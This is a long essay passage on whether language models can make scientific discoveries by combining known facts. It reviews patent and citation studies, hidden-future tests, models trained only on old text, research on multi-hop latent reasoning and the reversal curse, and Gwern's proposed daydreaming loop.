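When an AI's answer matches somebody's private result, the match is stronger evidence of a leak if the AI was unlikely to find the answer on its own. Suppose somebody initially thinks there is a 5% chance that Mestre's results reached the agents, and that the agents would certainly have reported ART if they had those results. If they had an even chance of reporting ART without the results, the match doubles the odds of a leak, which raises its probability to just under 10%. If they had only a 1% chance, the probability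 rises to 84%.

ART was probably fairly easy to find once somebody looked in the right place. The agent that found it wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye", Mestre's team had noticed them, and Shipman suggested that others had too. This makes a leak less likely but also makes the discovery less impressive. Anthropic can't easily argue both that the pattern was obvious enough for Claude to find alone and that finding it took great insight. It can argue that the scale of the search was impressive, since people had not examined 200,000 enzymes in a day.

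Yoon and colleagues offer some direct evidence that Claude noticed the pattern itself. The session transcripts show it examining the DNA and recognising the repeats, and the researchers traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Claude therefore probably didn't recite a remembered result. This evidence doesn't rule out that its training had made it more inclined to look closely at this enzyme, which would be much harder to detect.

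Anthropic could test that possibility by inserting artificial arrays beside ordinary enzymes in a copy of the database and running the search again. If the agents reported the artificial arrays as reliably as they reported ART, they would not have needed inside knowledge to find it. Anthropic could also repeat the original search with a model whose training data end before 2022, when Mestre's team first came across the enzymes. Success would rule out a leak from the team through training, but failure would prove little because a model that old would probably be too weak to carry out the search.

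## Measuring the yield across whole fields

The fish-oil hypothesis, baricitinib and the unit distance proof are famous because they seemed to work. They can't show how often recombination succeeds, because people rarely write about combinations that failed. Large samples give a fairer estimate. Some researchers count combinations in millions of patents and papers, while others test whether a method could have predicted later discoveries from earlier publications.

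### Patents that combine existing technologies

The US patent office gives each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make the invention new. Code 505/160, for example, covers measuring or testing equipment that uses superconductors above 30 kelvin. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) used these codes to study patents from 1790 to 2010.

A patent counted as a new combination if no earlier patent had exactly the same set of codes. Suppose earlier patents have the sets {A} and {A, B}. A later patent with {A, B} reuses an old combination, while one with {B, C} makes a new combination and, if no earlier patent used C, also adds a new technology.

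About 77% of the patents had at least two codes. Single-code patents made up nearly half of the total in the nineteenth century but only about 12% by the end of the period. Until about 1870, new codes appeared almost as fast as new combinations. After that, new codes appeared much more slowly, but inventors kept producing about 60 new combinations for every 100 patents. The other 40 patents reused an existing set of codes, usually to improve an earlier invention.

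Inventors can apparently keep inventing for a long time with few new ingredients. The patent office's 161,000 codes allow about 13 billion pairs, and Youn and colleagues found that the gap between possible and actual combinations kept widening. They noted, however, that many of the missing combinations would be useless.

Many combinations join closely related technologies. The codes belong to 474 broad classes, and about half of recent multi-code patents have all their codes in one class. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, which launched genetic engineering, has 20 of its 24 codes in a single class.

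The 60% figure doesn't measure the share of inventions that came from recombination in the strict sense, because the codes don't record whether the inventor had to run new experiments. The figure would also be higher if the patent office divided technology more finely, because more patents would then count as new combinations. The study also doesn't assess the quality of the inventions.

### Unusual pairings in scientific papers

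Researchers often use citations as a rough measure of a scientific paper's quality. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi and colleagues examined 17.9 million papers to see whether those that draw on unusual combinations of earlier work are cited more often.

They looked at pairs of journals that appear together in a paper's reference list. To find out which pairs were unusual, they shuffled the citations between papers many times by computer, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same. They then compared how often a pair occurred in reality with how often it occurred in the shuffled versions:

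z = (actual count − average shuffled count) ÷ standard deviation of the shuffled counts

If two journals actually appear together 40 times but average 100 times after shuffling, with a standard deviation of 15, then z = −4 and the pair is unusual. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Each paper has many such pairs. Uzzi and colleagues called a paper conventional if its median z was in the top half of all papers, and said it had an unusual element if at least a tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance would predict. The table shows how many papers per 100 became "hits", meaning they were in the top 5% for citations after eight years.

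| Reference list as a whole | With an unusual element | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful papers therefore added something unusual to mostly familiar work. The proof about unit distances was a bit like this, since it started from Erdős's grid and added number theory that geometers rarely used.

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) compared each paper with a model's prediction instead of a random shuffle. The model predicted the next year's combinations from how closely topics were already connected and how often researchers used them. A paper's surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave its combination. With base-2 logarithms, a combination with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits of surprise.

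This formula looks like the one for optimisation power, but it doesn't measure quality, because a worthless combination can also be very surprising.

Shi and Evans calculated surprise separately for a paper's keywords and for the journals it cited. Among nearly 20 million biomedical papers, those with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as an average paper to be in the top 10% for citations that year. Papers that cited the most surprising journals were four times as likely, and those that ranked highest on both were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them reached the top 10%.

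The two scores were almost unrelated. A paper on BLAST, a program for searching DNA and protein databases, was in the 97th percentile for surprising journals but the 15th for surprising keywords. It combined ideas from distant fields into a very useful tool without making a surprising biological discovery. Nobel-winning papers had surprising keywords but fairly ordinary journals. Shi and Evans suggest that prize committees reward advances within their own discipline and undervalue work that crosses into others.

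Different measures of novelty can disagree about the same paper. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) tested Uzzi's measure and a new one based on the papers' text against expert labels such as "Technical Advance" and "Interesting Hypothesis". The new measure matched the labels better. Its developers ran the comparison, but the result is plausible because Uzzi's measure relies on reference lists, which only indirectly record a paper's ideas.

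### What citations leave out

A citation shows that somebody noticed a paper, but the paper may still be wrong. According to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on attempts to repeat published studies, only 39% of the psychology studies in one project gave a significant result when repeated. In economics, 11 of 18 studies replicated, as did 13 of 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science*. The studies that failed to replicate had been cited more often than those that replicated.

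Readers correct themselves only a little when a finding fails to replicate. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) followed 228 papers whose findings others could not repeat. The published failures were associated with an average fall of 14% in later citations.

In some fields, more reliable work does attract more citations. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that reproducible models published between 2013 and 2020 received about 30% more citations. Citation counts therefore don't consistently favor either true or false findings.

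*NoveltyScope* (2026), which describes a tool for judging how new a paper is, cites evidence that novel research often takes longer to gain recognition. Eight years would have been too short for Vosgerau's long-neglected report on magnesium and migraine to gain it.

Failed projects cause a bigger problem because they rarely appear in these samples. Suppose researchers start 100 unusual projects and 100 ordinary ones. The unusual projects lead to ten papers, three of them hits, and the ordinary projects lead to 60 papers, six of them hits. The unusual projects produce hits half as often (3% against 6%), but they look three times as successful in a sample of published papers (30% against 10%). Researchers can't tell from a database of published papers whether the real numbers are similar.

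Citation studies can therefore show what successful papers tend to look like, but a researcher or an AI system can't use them to estimate how likely an unusual idea is to work.

### Hiding the future

A hidden-future test comes closer to answering that, because it counts a method's failures as well as its successes. Researchers choose a cutoff date and give the method only earlier publications. The method ranks possible discoveries, and the researchers check how many of the top candidates appeared in later work.

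*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) argues that later literature is a better test than the judgment of a panel or a language model, because it exists independently of any rater. Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers and their own writing.

The usual score is enrichment, which is the hit rate among a method's top candidates divided by the hit rate of candidates picked at random. Suppose 100 of 10,000 materials later turn out to have a useful property, so a random pick succeeds 1% of the time. If a method's top 50 includes ten of those 100, its hit rate is 20% and its enrichment is 20.

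The base-2 logarithm of enrichment converts it to bits, so an enrichment of 20 is about 4.3 bits. Picking out a useful material takes log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, so testing the candidates must supply the remaining 2.3. Adding absurd candidates to the starting list raises enrichment, just as it raises optimisation power.

In 2019 Tshitoyan and colleagues used a hidden-future test on materials science. They trained a program called Word2Vec on the abstracts of published papers. Word2Vec represents each word as a point in space and places words used in similar contexts near each other. A compound can therefore end up close to "thermoelectric" (able to turn heat into electricity) even if no abstract mentions the two together. The researchers predicted that the closest compounds would turn out to be thermoelectric.

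*Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) repeated that test and added information about who wrote the papers. The program takes random walks through the literature. A walk might start at "ferroelectric" (a type of electrical behaviour useful in sensors), move to a paper that mentions the word, then to one of its authors, then to another paper by that author, and finally to a compound studied in that paper. The program gives a high rank to compounds that many walks reach.

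Both programs chose 50 candidates for each property from about 100,000 compounds, using papers published before 2001. Sourati and Evans checked the predictions against discoveries up to 2018. The hit rate roughly doubled when a program used information about who had studied what. They also ranked about 4,000 approved drugs for 100 diseases, where the gain from this information was 43%.

The gain was largest for COVID-19. With a cutoff at the start of 2020, about 38% of the best method's predictions entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the method that used only the content of papers.

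### Predicting what scientists will study

When a drug enters a trial, it shows that doctors thought the drug was worth testing, not that it works. Hydroxychloroquine entered trials and generally didn't help. The COVID-19 result is good evidence that the program could predict which drugs researchers would test, but it provides little evidence about whether the program could find effective treatments.

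The study's program could predict who would make a discovery as well as what they would find. Of the 50 scientists it ranked highest for discovering thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials, 40% published such a discovery within a year. Discoveries also tended to come sooner when more scientists had worked on both the material and the property. So how long a discovery takes depends partly on whether anyone is in a position to notice the connection, as Swanson suspected.

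A method that makes predictions about neglected topics can score poorly even if its predictions are good. Suppose it makes 50 predictions, and researchers test only ten and confirm eight. If 20 of the 40 untested predictions are also true, its real success rate is 56%, but it scores 16% because untested predictions count as failures. Suppose a second method sticks to popular topics, so researchers test all 50 of its predictions and confirm 15. It scores 30%, almost twice as high as the first method, although its real success rate is only about half as high.

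*Hakken* (2026) describes a newer system for predicting discoveries. Its developers can't count an unconfirmed prediction as false, because the discovery may not have happened yet. They divide the future into two-year periods to see which predictions come true quickly and which take up to a decade. This helps with slow discoveries, but not with ideas that nobody tests or with predictions that a laboratory tested, found to be wrong and never wrote up.

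Sourati and Evans tried to get around this by scoring untested predictions with calculations from physics and with data on how proteins interact. They adjusted their program to avoid connections that scientists were likely to notice. With a moderate adjustment, the predictions became much less likely to appear in later papers, but their calculated scores stayed high and sometimes rose. This suggests scientists are overlooking good candidates. But the calculations are predictions too, and somebody would still have to make the materials or test the drugs.

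### How many of the predictions are new

The 2026 tests cover much more than pairs of a material and a property. *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (2026) describes ForeSCITE, a system that represents the conclusions of biomedical papers as points in space and learns how they shift over time. It then projects those shifts past the cutoff date and translates the new points back into sentences. Its developers held back 236,057 conclusions published after March 2023 to test it. A written hypothesis is more informative than a pair of terms but harder to score, because someone has to decide whether two differently worded sentences make the same claim.

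In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used a simpler unit. They had a language model break papers about language models into short statements of method, then grouped similar statements into "idea atoms". The papers from before 2025 gave 191 atoms, which can form 1,143,135 groups of three. One program learned which atoms tend to occur together in a paper, and another estimated whether existing researchers had the background to think of a given combination.

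The 2,424 combinations in papers from 2025 were held out as the future to predict. The first program's 10,000 top-ranked combinations included 762 of them, whereas a random list of that length would include about 21. This is an enrichment of 35.9 times, or 5.2 bits.

But most of those hits were not new. Of the 2,424 combinations, 1,013 had already appeared in an earlier paper, and these account for 733 of the 762 hits. The program found 72% of the repeated combinations but only about 2% of the new ones (29 of 1,411). A random list would have included 12 of the new ones, so the enrichment for new combinations was only 2.35.

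Artiles and colleagues then set the system to favor combinations that existing researchers were unlikely to think of. At one setting, the number of new combinations found rose to 40, an enrichment of 3.24, while the total number of hits fell to 453. With a stronger preference, 16 of 31 hits were new, and with a still stronger one, the system found nothing.

| Test | Compared with | Improvement in hit rate | Bits |
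|---|---|---|---|
| Sourati and Evans, energy materials | Word patterns alone | About 2 times | 1.0 |
| Sourati and Evans, drugs for 100 diseases | Content alone | 1.43 times | 0.5 |
| Sourati and Evans, COVID-19 trials | Content alone | 3.8 times | 1.9 |
| Artiles and colleagues, all combinations | Random choice | 35.9 times | 5.2 |
| Artiles and colleagues, new combinations | Random choice | 2.35 to 3.24 times | 1.2 to 1.7 |

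Picking out one of the new combinations takes log2(1,143,135 ÷ 1,411), or about 9.7 bits of information, and even the best setting supplied less than a fifth of that. Someone reading that list of 10,000 would find one new combination for every 250 entries.

The enrichment for new combinations may be a little too low, because combinations already in use took up some of the 10,000 places. If they filled half the list, the 29 new hits came from only 5,000 candidates, and the enrichment would be nearly 5 instead of 2.35. On the other hand, some of the ideas in the hidden future were probably already circulating in 2024, when researchers wrote many of the papers for early 2025 conferences.

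A hit also means only that someone published a paper with those ingredients, and the idea in it may not have worked very well. Artiles and colleagues call their one-year test an early proxy and say the strongest evidence would be whether neglected ideas later become productive. (Two of them co-founded a company that sells tools for finding research ideas.)

Their study also compared the system with ordinary language models. When asked separately 300 times for a promising combination, Claude Opus 4.7 produced the equivalent of only about 57 different ideas, compared with 225 for the new system. In a small blind comparison, expert raters gave the two systems' ideas the same average score for quality. A language model's ideas can therefore be good individually but highly repetitive.

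### When the model already knows the answer

Hidden-future tests are harder to run fairly on language models, which may have read about the discovery during training. *RATIO* (2026), a test of how well search systems find papers that could inspire new ideas, gave much higher scores when its developers split the data without regard to publication date. They suspected the systems had already seen the test papers or close copies of them.

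The simplest solution is to test a model only on discoveries published after its training data ends, but companies don't always disclose that date. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) used the month of release instead for two recent models, DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3. This is cautious, since a model can't have been trained on anything published after its release, but it leaves a very short test period. The study's papers ran to mid-October 2026, so DeepSeek V4.1, released in September, had only a few weeks of new discoveries to anticipate.

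Another approach is to disguise the question by replacing its original terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a language model which of two rival proposals had reinterpreted the evidence. Einstein's relativity, for example, reinterpreted equations that Lorentz had explained by an invisible medium called the aether. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the original terms but only 48% of the time with the replacements, which is no better than guessing.

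Two of the five examples were invented, so the model could not have read about them, yet its accuracy on those fell from 83% to 25% when the terms were replaced. Replacing the terms must therefore have removed information that the model needed to reason, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show that the model was relying on memory. In the relativity example, replacing the terms hid too little. The model still got it right every time, because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

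### Forecasting the results of experiments

A model can try to predict how an experiment will turn out instead of proposing a discovery. In 2024 Luo and colleagues gave language models and neuroscientists two versions of a recent paper's abstract, the original and one changed to report a different but plausible result. The models picked the original more often than the neuroscientists did.

A correct forecast suggests that earlier research had already implied part of the result. If nothing published before the experiment was relevant to it, nobody could do better than chance. The accuracy of the forecasts therefore roughly measures how much a reader could have learned without running the experiment.

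If an experiment has two possible results that seem equally likely to someone who knows nothing about the subject, learning the result gives that person 1 bit of information. The table shows how much of this bit a forecaster already has, assuming the forecaster has the same, justified confidence in every forecast.

| Forecasts that are correct | Bits already in the literature | Bits the experiment adds |
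|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.08 |

If a forecaster were right 80% of the time, experiments would still supply nearly three-quarters of the information. Forecasts at that level are more useful for deciding which experiments to run first than for replacing them.

Tests on published abstracts probably make results look more predictable than they are. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so the opening sentences may contain clues to it. They are also more likely to run experiments they expect to succeed, and less likely to publish when a treatment has no effect. A model that always predicted that the treatment would work would do well on such a sample but badly on a record of every experiment.

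Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, tested general rules instead of single results. Their system, Theorizer, read 13,744 papers, mostly about AI, and proposed rules such as "X increases Y". Its sources went up to June 2025. A language model then turned each rule into specific predictions and looked for evidence in papers from the following six months.

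The researchers asked for some rules that were likely to be accurate and others that were new. They also compared rules based on the papers with rules that the model wrote from memory.

| Type of rule | Source | Share of relevant evidence that agreed | Rules with any relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Memory | 88% | 45% |
| Accurate | Papers | 90% | 51% |
| New | Memory | 34% | 4% |
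| New | Papers | 61% | 16% |

Reading the papers hardly improved the model's safe rules, which it could already write from memory, but greatly improved its new ones. This is the most encouraging result here for recombination, because it suggests that the papers contained clues the model would not have used without reading them.

But 84% of the new rules based on papers had no relevant evidence after six months, so the 61% comes from a small and possibly unusual group. The model was also overconfident about these rules, giving them an average probability of 76%. The gap was much larger for new rules from memory, with an estimate of 67% against 34% agreement. Also, AI researchers mostly publish methods that improve on earlier ones, so a rule predicting that a technique will help has a good chance of being supported.

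### Models that have read nothing recent

The most direct way to keep a discovery out of a model's training data is to train only on text written before the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Several groups have built models with early cutoffs. The largest in the table is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces another and measures how much worse each model becomes at predicting text written after its cutoff.

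| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Increase in prediction error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 41% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 30% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 40% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | 1899 | 35% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 19% |

These increases are expected if later text is unfamiliar, but they don't prove that a cutoff is clean, because language and subject matter also change over time. A weak model may also predict every period badly.

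Keeping later text out is hard in practice. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that Talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president from 1933. According to Zhang, a reporter for *Science and Technology Daily*, it could also answer some questions about the 1950s, partly because old documents often carry the wrong date. A few stray sentences from later text would spoil a test if they mentioned the discovery.

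A model's training data can also thin out before its stated cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a nominal cutoff of 1840. Its predictions began to get worse on events from before that date, because the court chronicles that made up much of its training text ended in 1820. Historians compiled the next set in 1856, so the training text had little about the 1820s and 1830s. If such a model fails to make a discovery, the reason may be that its training text lacked one of the facts needed.

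Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to Hassabis's test. Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it some of the observations that led to quantum theory and relativity. Zhang reports that one of the model's answers described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its other answers only imitated the physics writing of the period.

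The prompts also gave the model a lot of help. Hla chose which observations to describe and supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, so the model started with some of the hints, and Gowers would count finding them as part of the difficulty. One good answer among many bad ones is also weak evidence, unless somebody could have picked it out without knowing modern physics.

General relativity is a poor test of recombination because it required a new theory. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that a language model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with them. Even if he is right, a model might be good at combining known facts.

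The writer Robin Sloan tried a more suitable question, asking Talkie whether electric circuits might correspond in some way to George Boole's logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Claude Shannon showed in 1937 that they do, and the idea became a foundation of digital computing. Both subjects were public knowledge before Talkie's cutoff, and Sloan's question put them side by side. Talkie replied, "I think not." Sloan admitted that the test was unfair, because nobody had trained the model to reason at length before answering.

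Talkie is also a weak model by current standards. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, it scored between 20 and 23 on knowledge, compared with 98 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its failures are therefore weak evidence of what a strong model could do with the same information.

More text would help only up to a point. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's developers hoped to collect more than a trillion, which they thought would be enough for a model as capable as GPT-3.5. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, and it is far weaker than the models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026.

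A later cutoff would allow a stronger model, because much more text survives from recent decades. Researchers could take a model trained only on text published through 1985 and test it on Swanson's fish-oil problem, since its training data would not contain the answer. They could also test it on hundreds of later discoveries of the same kind, mixed with plausible combinations that turned out to be wrong, and count how many of each it proposed.

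Talkie's developers have already provided one control, a modern model with the same design, trained with the same amount of computation. If both models failed to combine two facts stated in the question, the likely cause would be their size or training method rather than the age of their training data.

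## Why a language model can hold two facts and not join them

Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models do not notice connections between the facts they have memorised. In a conversation that Marginal Revolution quotes, he argued that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

The same post quotes a reply from 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them", though the reply's writer had since become less sure of it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern offered other explanations in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed after training, so it can't learn from its own ideas. It also runs only when someone prompts it, while people's minds wander all day. And useful links between distant subjects are so rare that finding one takes a lot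 of searching.

In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the software engineer Goedecke rejected the view that models can only repeat their training data, because people also build ideas out of what they have read. He thought models might lack experiments, or software that prompts them for ideas in the right way. He considered mathematics the best argument against blaming a lack of experiments, since it needs no laboratory and models had not yet produced interesting results there.

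The results of 2026 partly support the reply that models hadn't joined the facts because nobody had asked them to. A model disproved the unit distance conjecture after OpenAI staff gave it the problem, and models have since settled many other famous questions that people put to them. The results also fit the idea that good links are hard to recognise, because success came fastest in mathematics, where answers are easier to check than Co-Scientist's proposals in biology. This success reverses Goedecke's argument from mathematics, and a lack of experiments now looks like a better explanation for slower progress in other fields.

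Fixed weights seem to matter less than Gwern suspected, at least within a single problem, because a model can write down what it has tried and reread it. It is still unclear whether models would discover more if they thought unprompted. In nearly all the successes, a person chose the question or at least the place to look.

### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

To answer the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model has to link Russ to his spouse, Hay, and Hay to a birthplace, the invented city of Showing. If the prompt states both facts, the model can look back at the text and match the names. If the facts are only in its weights, the name "Russ" has to trigger the first fact, and the result has to trigger the second.

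A standard model passes each word through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. If the name "Hay" emerges only in layer 20 and the fact about Hay's birthplace is stored in layer 10, the model has already passed the layer it needs. Written reasoning, often called chain of thought, avoids this because once the model has written "Hay", the name enters at the bottom of the stack like any other word, and the model can retrieve the birthplace when it reaches layer 10.

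In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt compared how well models join facts given in the prompt with how well they join facts they have to remember. When the prompt contained tables of the necessary facts and repeated both the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-step and three-step question, and over three-quarters of the four-step ones, without written reasoning. When it had to remember the facts, it did worse than the older Claude Opus 4, which got 31% of two-step questions right. The test with tables was easy because the model only had to match words, but it shows that the main difficulty is using one remembered fact to retrieve another.

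### Two facts learned separately

Early tests of this ability were hard to interpret. A model might answer a two-step question correctly because the first and last items had already appeared together in its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore removed questions where the two items might have appeared in the same text.

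In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts instead. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, 693 pairs of facts like those about Russ and Hay, with the two facts of each pair in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training also included the two-step question and its answer. They then asked the models two-step questions about the other 243 pairs. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They answered the two-step questions well when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they couldn't.

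The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly across layers, the first would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced one model to store the facts in the right order, and it still failed to join them. Models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when one fact was invented and the other was a real-world fact from earlier training. Accuracy on these mixed pairs averaged about 20%. The model had learned the real-world fact in about 65% of cases, so it joined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it had both.

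In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues trained small models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of these people also appeared in examples that joined two facts, such as a statement of when somebody's friend was born. The models could then answer new two-step questions about those people, but never about the others.

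| Experiment | Facts | Two-step accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues | Both invented, separate documents | Chance |
| Balesni and colleagues | One invented, one already known | About 20% |
| Karmim and colleagues | People absent from joined examples | 1 to 2% |
| Karmim and colleagues | People present in joined examples | Up to 76% |
| Greenblatt, GPT-4 | Real facts | 9.7% |
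| Greenblatt, Gemini 3 Pro | Real facts | 60% |

Joined examples that named the friend did not help on their own, while the useful ones left the name out, as the test questions did. The models also stayed at chance on three-step questions, even for people whose two-step questions they could answer. Karmim and colleagues concluded that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of joining facts.

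Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside a small eight-layer model to find out why, in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. By the fifth layer, the model had correctly identified the middle item, the equivalent of Hay, so the layers above had to look up the second fact. But during training on single facts, the answer had already formed by the fifth layer, and the upper layers had learned only to turn it into a word. They could look up the second fact only if it had been part of a joined example in training.

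To fix this, they made the upper four layers identical to the lower four, so the model ran the same layers twice. On the second pass, it could use the layers that had already learned to look up facts. This "looped" model answered every kind of two-step question in the test.

### What the largest models can do

The largest commercial models have become much better at joining facts without writing out their reasoning. In Greenblatt's test, Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of three-step questions right. Part of this came from extra room to compute. When the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no useful information, the model's accuracy on two-step questions rose from 46% to 60%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt couldn't completely rule out hidden written reasoning.

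Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol could manage about two or three reasoning steps, and GPT-6 Astra about four or five. In one series of questions, each new version added a step at the beginning. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 100% to 70%, 62% and finally 20%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30%, 0%, 4% and 0%. Subramani wrote only 24 questions and chose them informally, so the results are a rough guide.

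Subramani suspects that GPT-6 Astra improved because it uses a looped design. That would fit the small-scale experiment, but other results make it less certain. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models to predict every word of a text, as companies do, instead of only the answers to questions. Trained this way, a looped model answered almost no two-step questions if the middle item had never appeared in a joined example. A design that passed the middle item to the second loop as though it were a written word worked almost perfectly when trained only on answers, but when trained on every word, it improved for a while and then got worse.

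Model size also matters. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models answered at least 99% of one-step questions about birth years, but only those with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% on two-step questions. Those models lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

These experiments help with Patel's question because noticing a link in passing is probably closer to silent joining than to written reasoning. A model that can join two facts only by writing out the middle item has to choose that item first. It can tell from the question about Russ that it should look for a spouse, but it can't tell from a question about treatments for Raynaud's syndrome that it should look for blood viscosity, and there may be hundreds of other possibilities.

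Models also seem to be worst at joining facts silently in the areas where new links are most likely. Swanson looked for pairs of literatures that no paper had brought together, so a model would have learned their facts from separate documents. Ordinary text often puts facts about well-known people and substances together, but it may never do so for an obscure compound. A high score on questions about Nobel prizewinners may therefore overstate how well a model would notice a link between two neglected papers.

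### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also fail to use a single fact because it learned the fact in the opposite order from the one a question needs. If its training text contains "Ida Voss composed *Grey Harbour*", the model may correctly complete "Ida Voss composed" but be unable to say who composed *Grey Harbour*. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse in 2023. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that reversing a statement is a fair test only if the reversed version follows from the original. For example, "Every poodle is a dog" doesn't imply that every dog is a poodle.

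*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that the failure is unavoidable in a simplified model trained on each fact in only one direction. One part of the model's weights stores the links from composer to work, and another would have to store the links from work to composer. Training only from composer to work leaves the second part at zero, so the model scores the right composer no higher than any other.

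Models seem to fail on reversed questions because of word order, not because they don't understand what "composed by" means. In controlled tests reported in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models that had seen facts in both orders answered forward and reversed questions almost equally well.

This matters when a search starts from a disease. A paper may report that fish oil lowers blood viscosity, but somebody looking for a treatment asks what lowers blood viscosity. Facts about popular subjects appear many times in both orders, so a large model can usually answer such questions about them. The model is more likely to miss a result that appeared in only one sentence, unless it finds the paper and reads it again. Putting the paper in the prompt solves both this problem and the two-step one, but somebody has to know which paper to include.

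### Gwern's daydreaming loop

Gwern proposed a way to find links that nobody knows to ask about. The idea comes from the brain's default mode network, a set of regions that are active when a person isn't concentrating on anything. A program would imitate daydreaming by repeating four steps:

1. Pick two concepts or pieces of text at random from a large store.
2. Ask a language model for a link between them that isn't obvious, such as a shared problem, an analogy or a contradiction.
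3. Ask a critic, which may be another language model, to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best results to the store, where they can become ingredients of further combinations.

Choosing the pairs at random should reduce the repetitiveness that Artiles and colleagues found in a language model's research ideas.

Gwern thought combining ideas in pairs would usually be enough, because a linked pair can be saved and combined with a third idea later. This works only if the first pair looks interesting by itself. Many of the facts behind the double helix were useful mainly because together they ruled out alternatives, so a critic might have rejected the early pairs. Gwern expected such cases to be too rare to be worth searching for.

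The loop would be expensive, because nearly all pairs would produce nothing useful. Gwern guessed from human daydreaming that background thinking might cost up to 20 times as much as the directed work, and suggested that a good answer could cost 100 times as much as an ordinary one. Few users would pay that much for an occasional insight, so Gwern expected AI companies to pay instead and to train cheaper models on the results.

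The cost depends mostly on the size of the store. If the model writes 1,000 tokens about each pair, at a dollar per million tokens, trying all five quadrillion pairs of published papers would cost $5 trillion. A store of 10,000 carefully chosen concepts has about 50 million pairs, which would cost about $50,000 to try.

At that price, the critic becomes the bigger problem. Suppose one pair in 100,000 leads to a good idea, so the 50 million pairs yield 500. A critic that accepts 90% of good ideas and only 1% of bad ones would pass 450 good ideas and about 500,000 bad ones. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the ideas it passed would be good. For half of them to be good, it could accept only about one bad idea in 110,000.

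A large search also tends to find ideas that the critic scores too highly. If the critic overrates confident writing or fashionable topics, ideas with those features will get the highest scores and become ingredients for the next round. Gwern called the process "dangerously self-adversarial" and wondered whether somebody outside the loop should review ideas before they enter the store. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, but medicine has no critic that is as easy to run.

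### Solving research problems from memory

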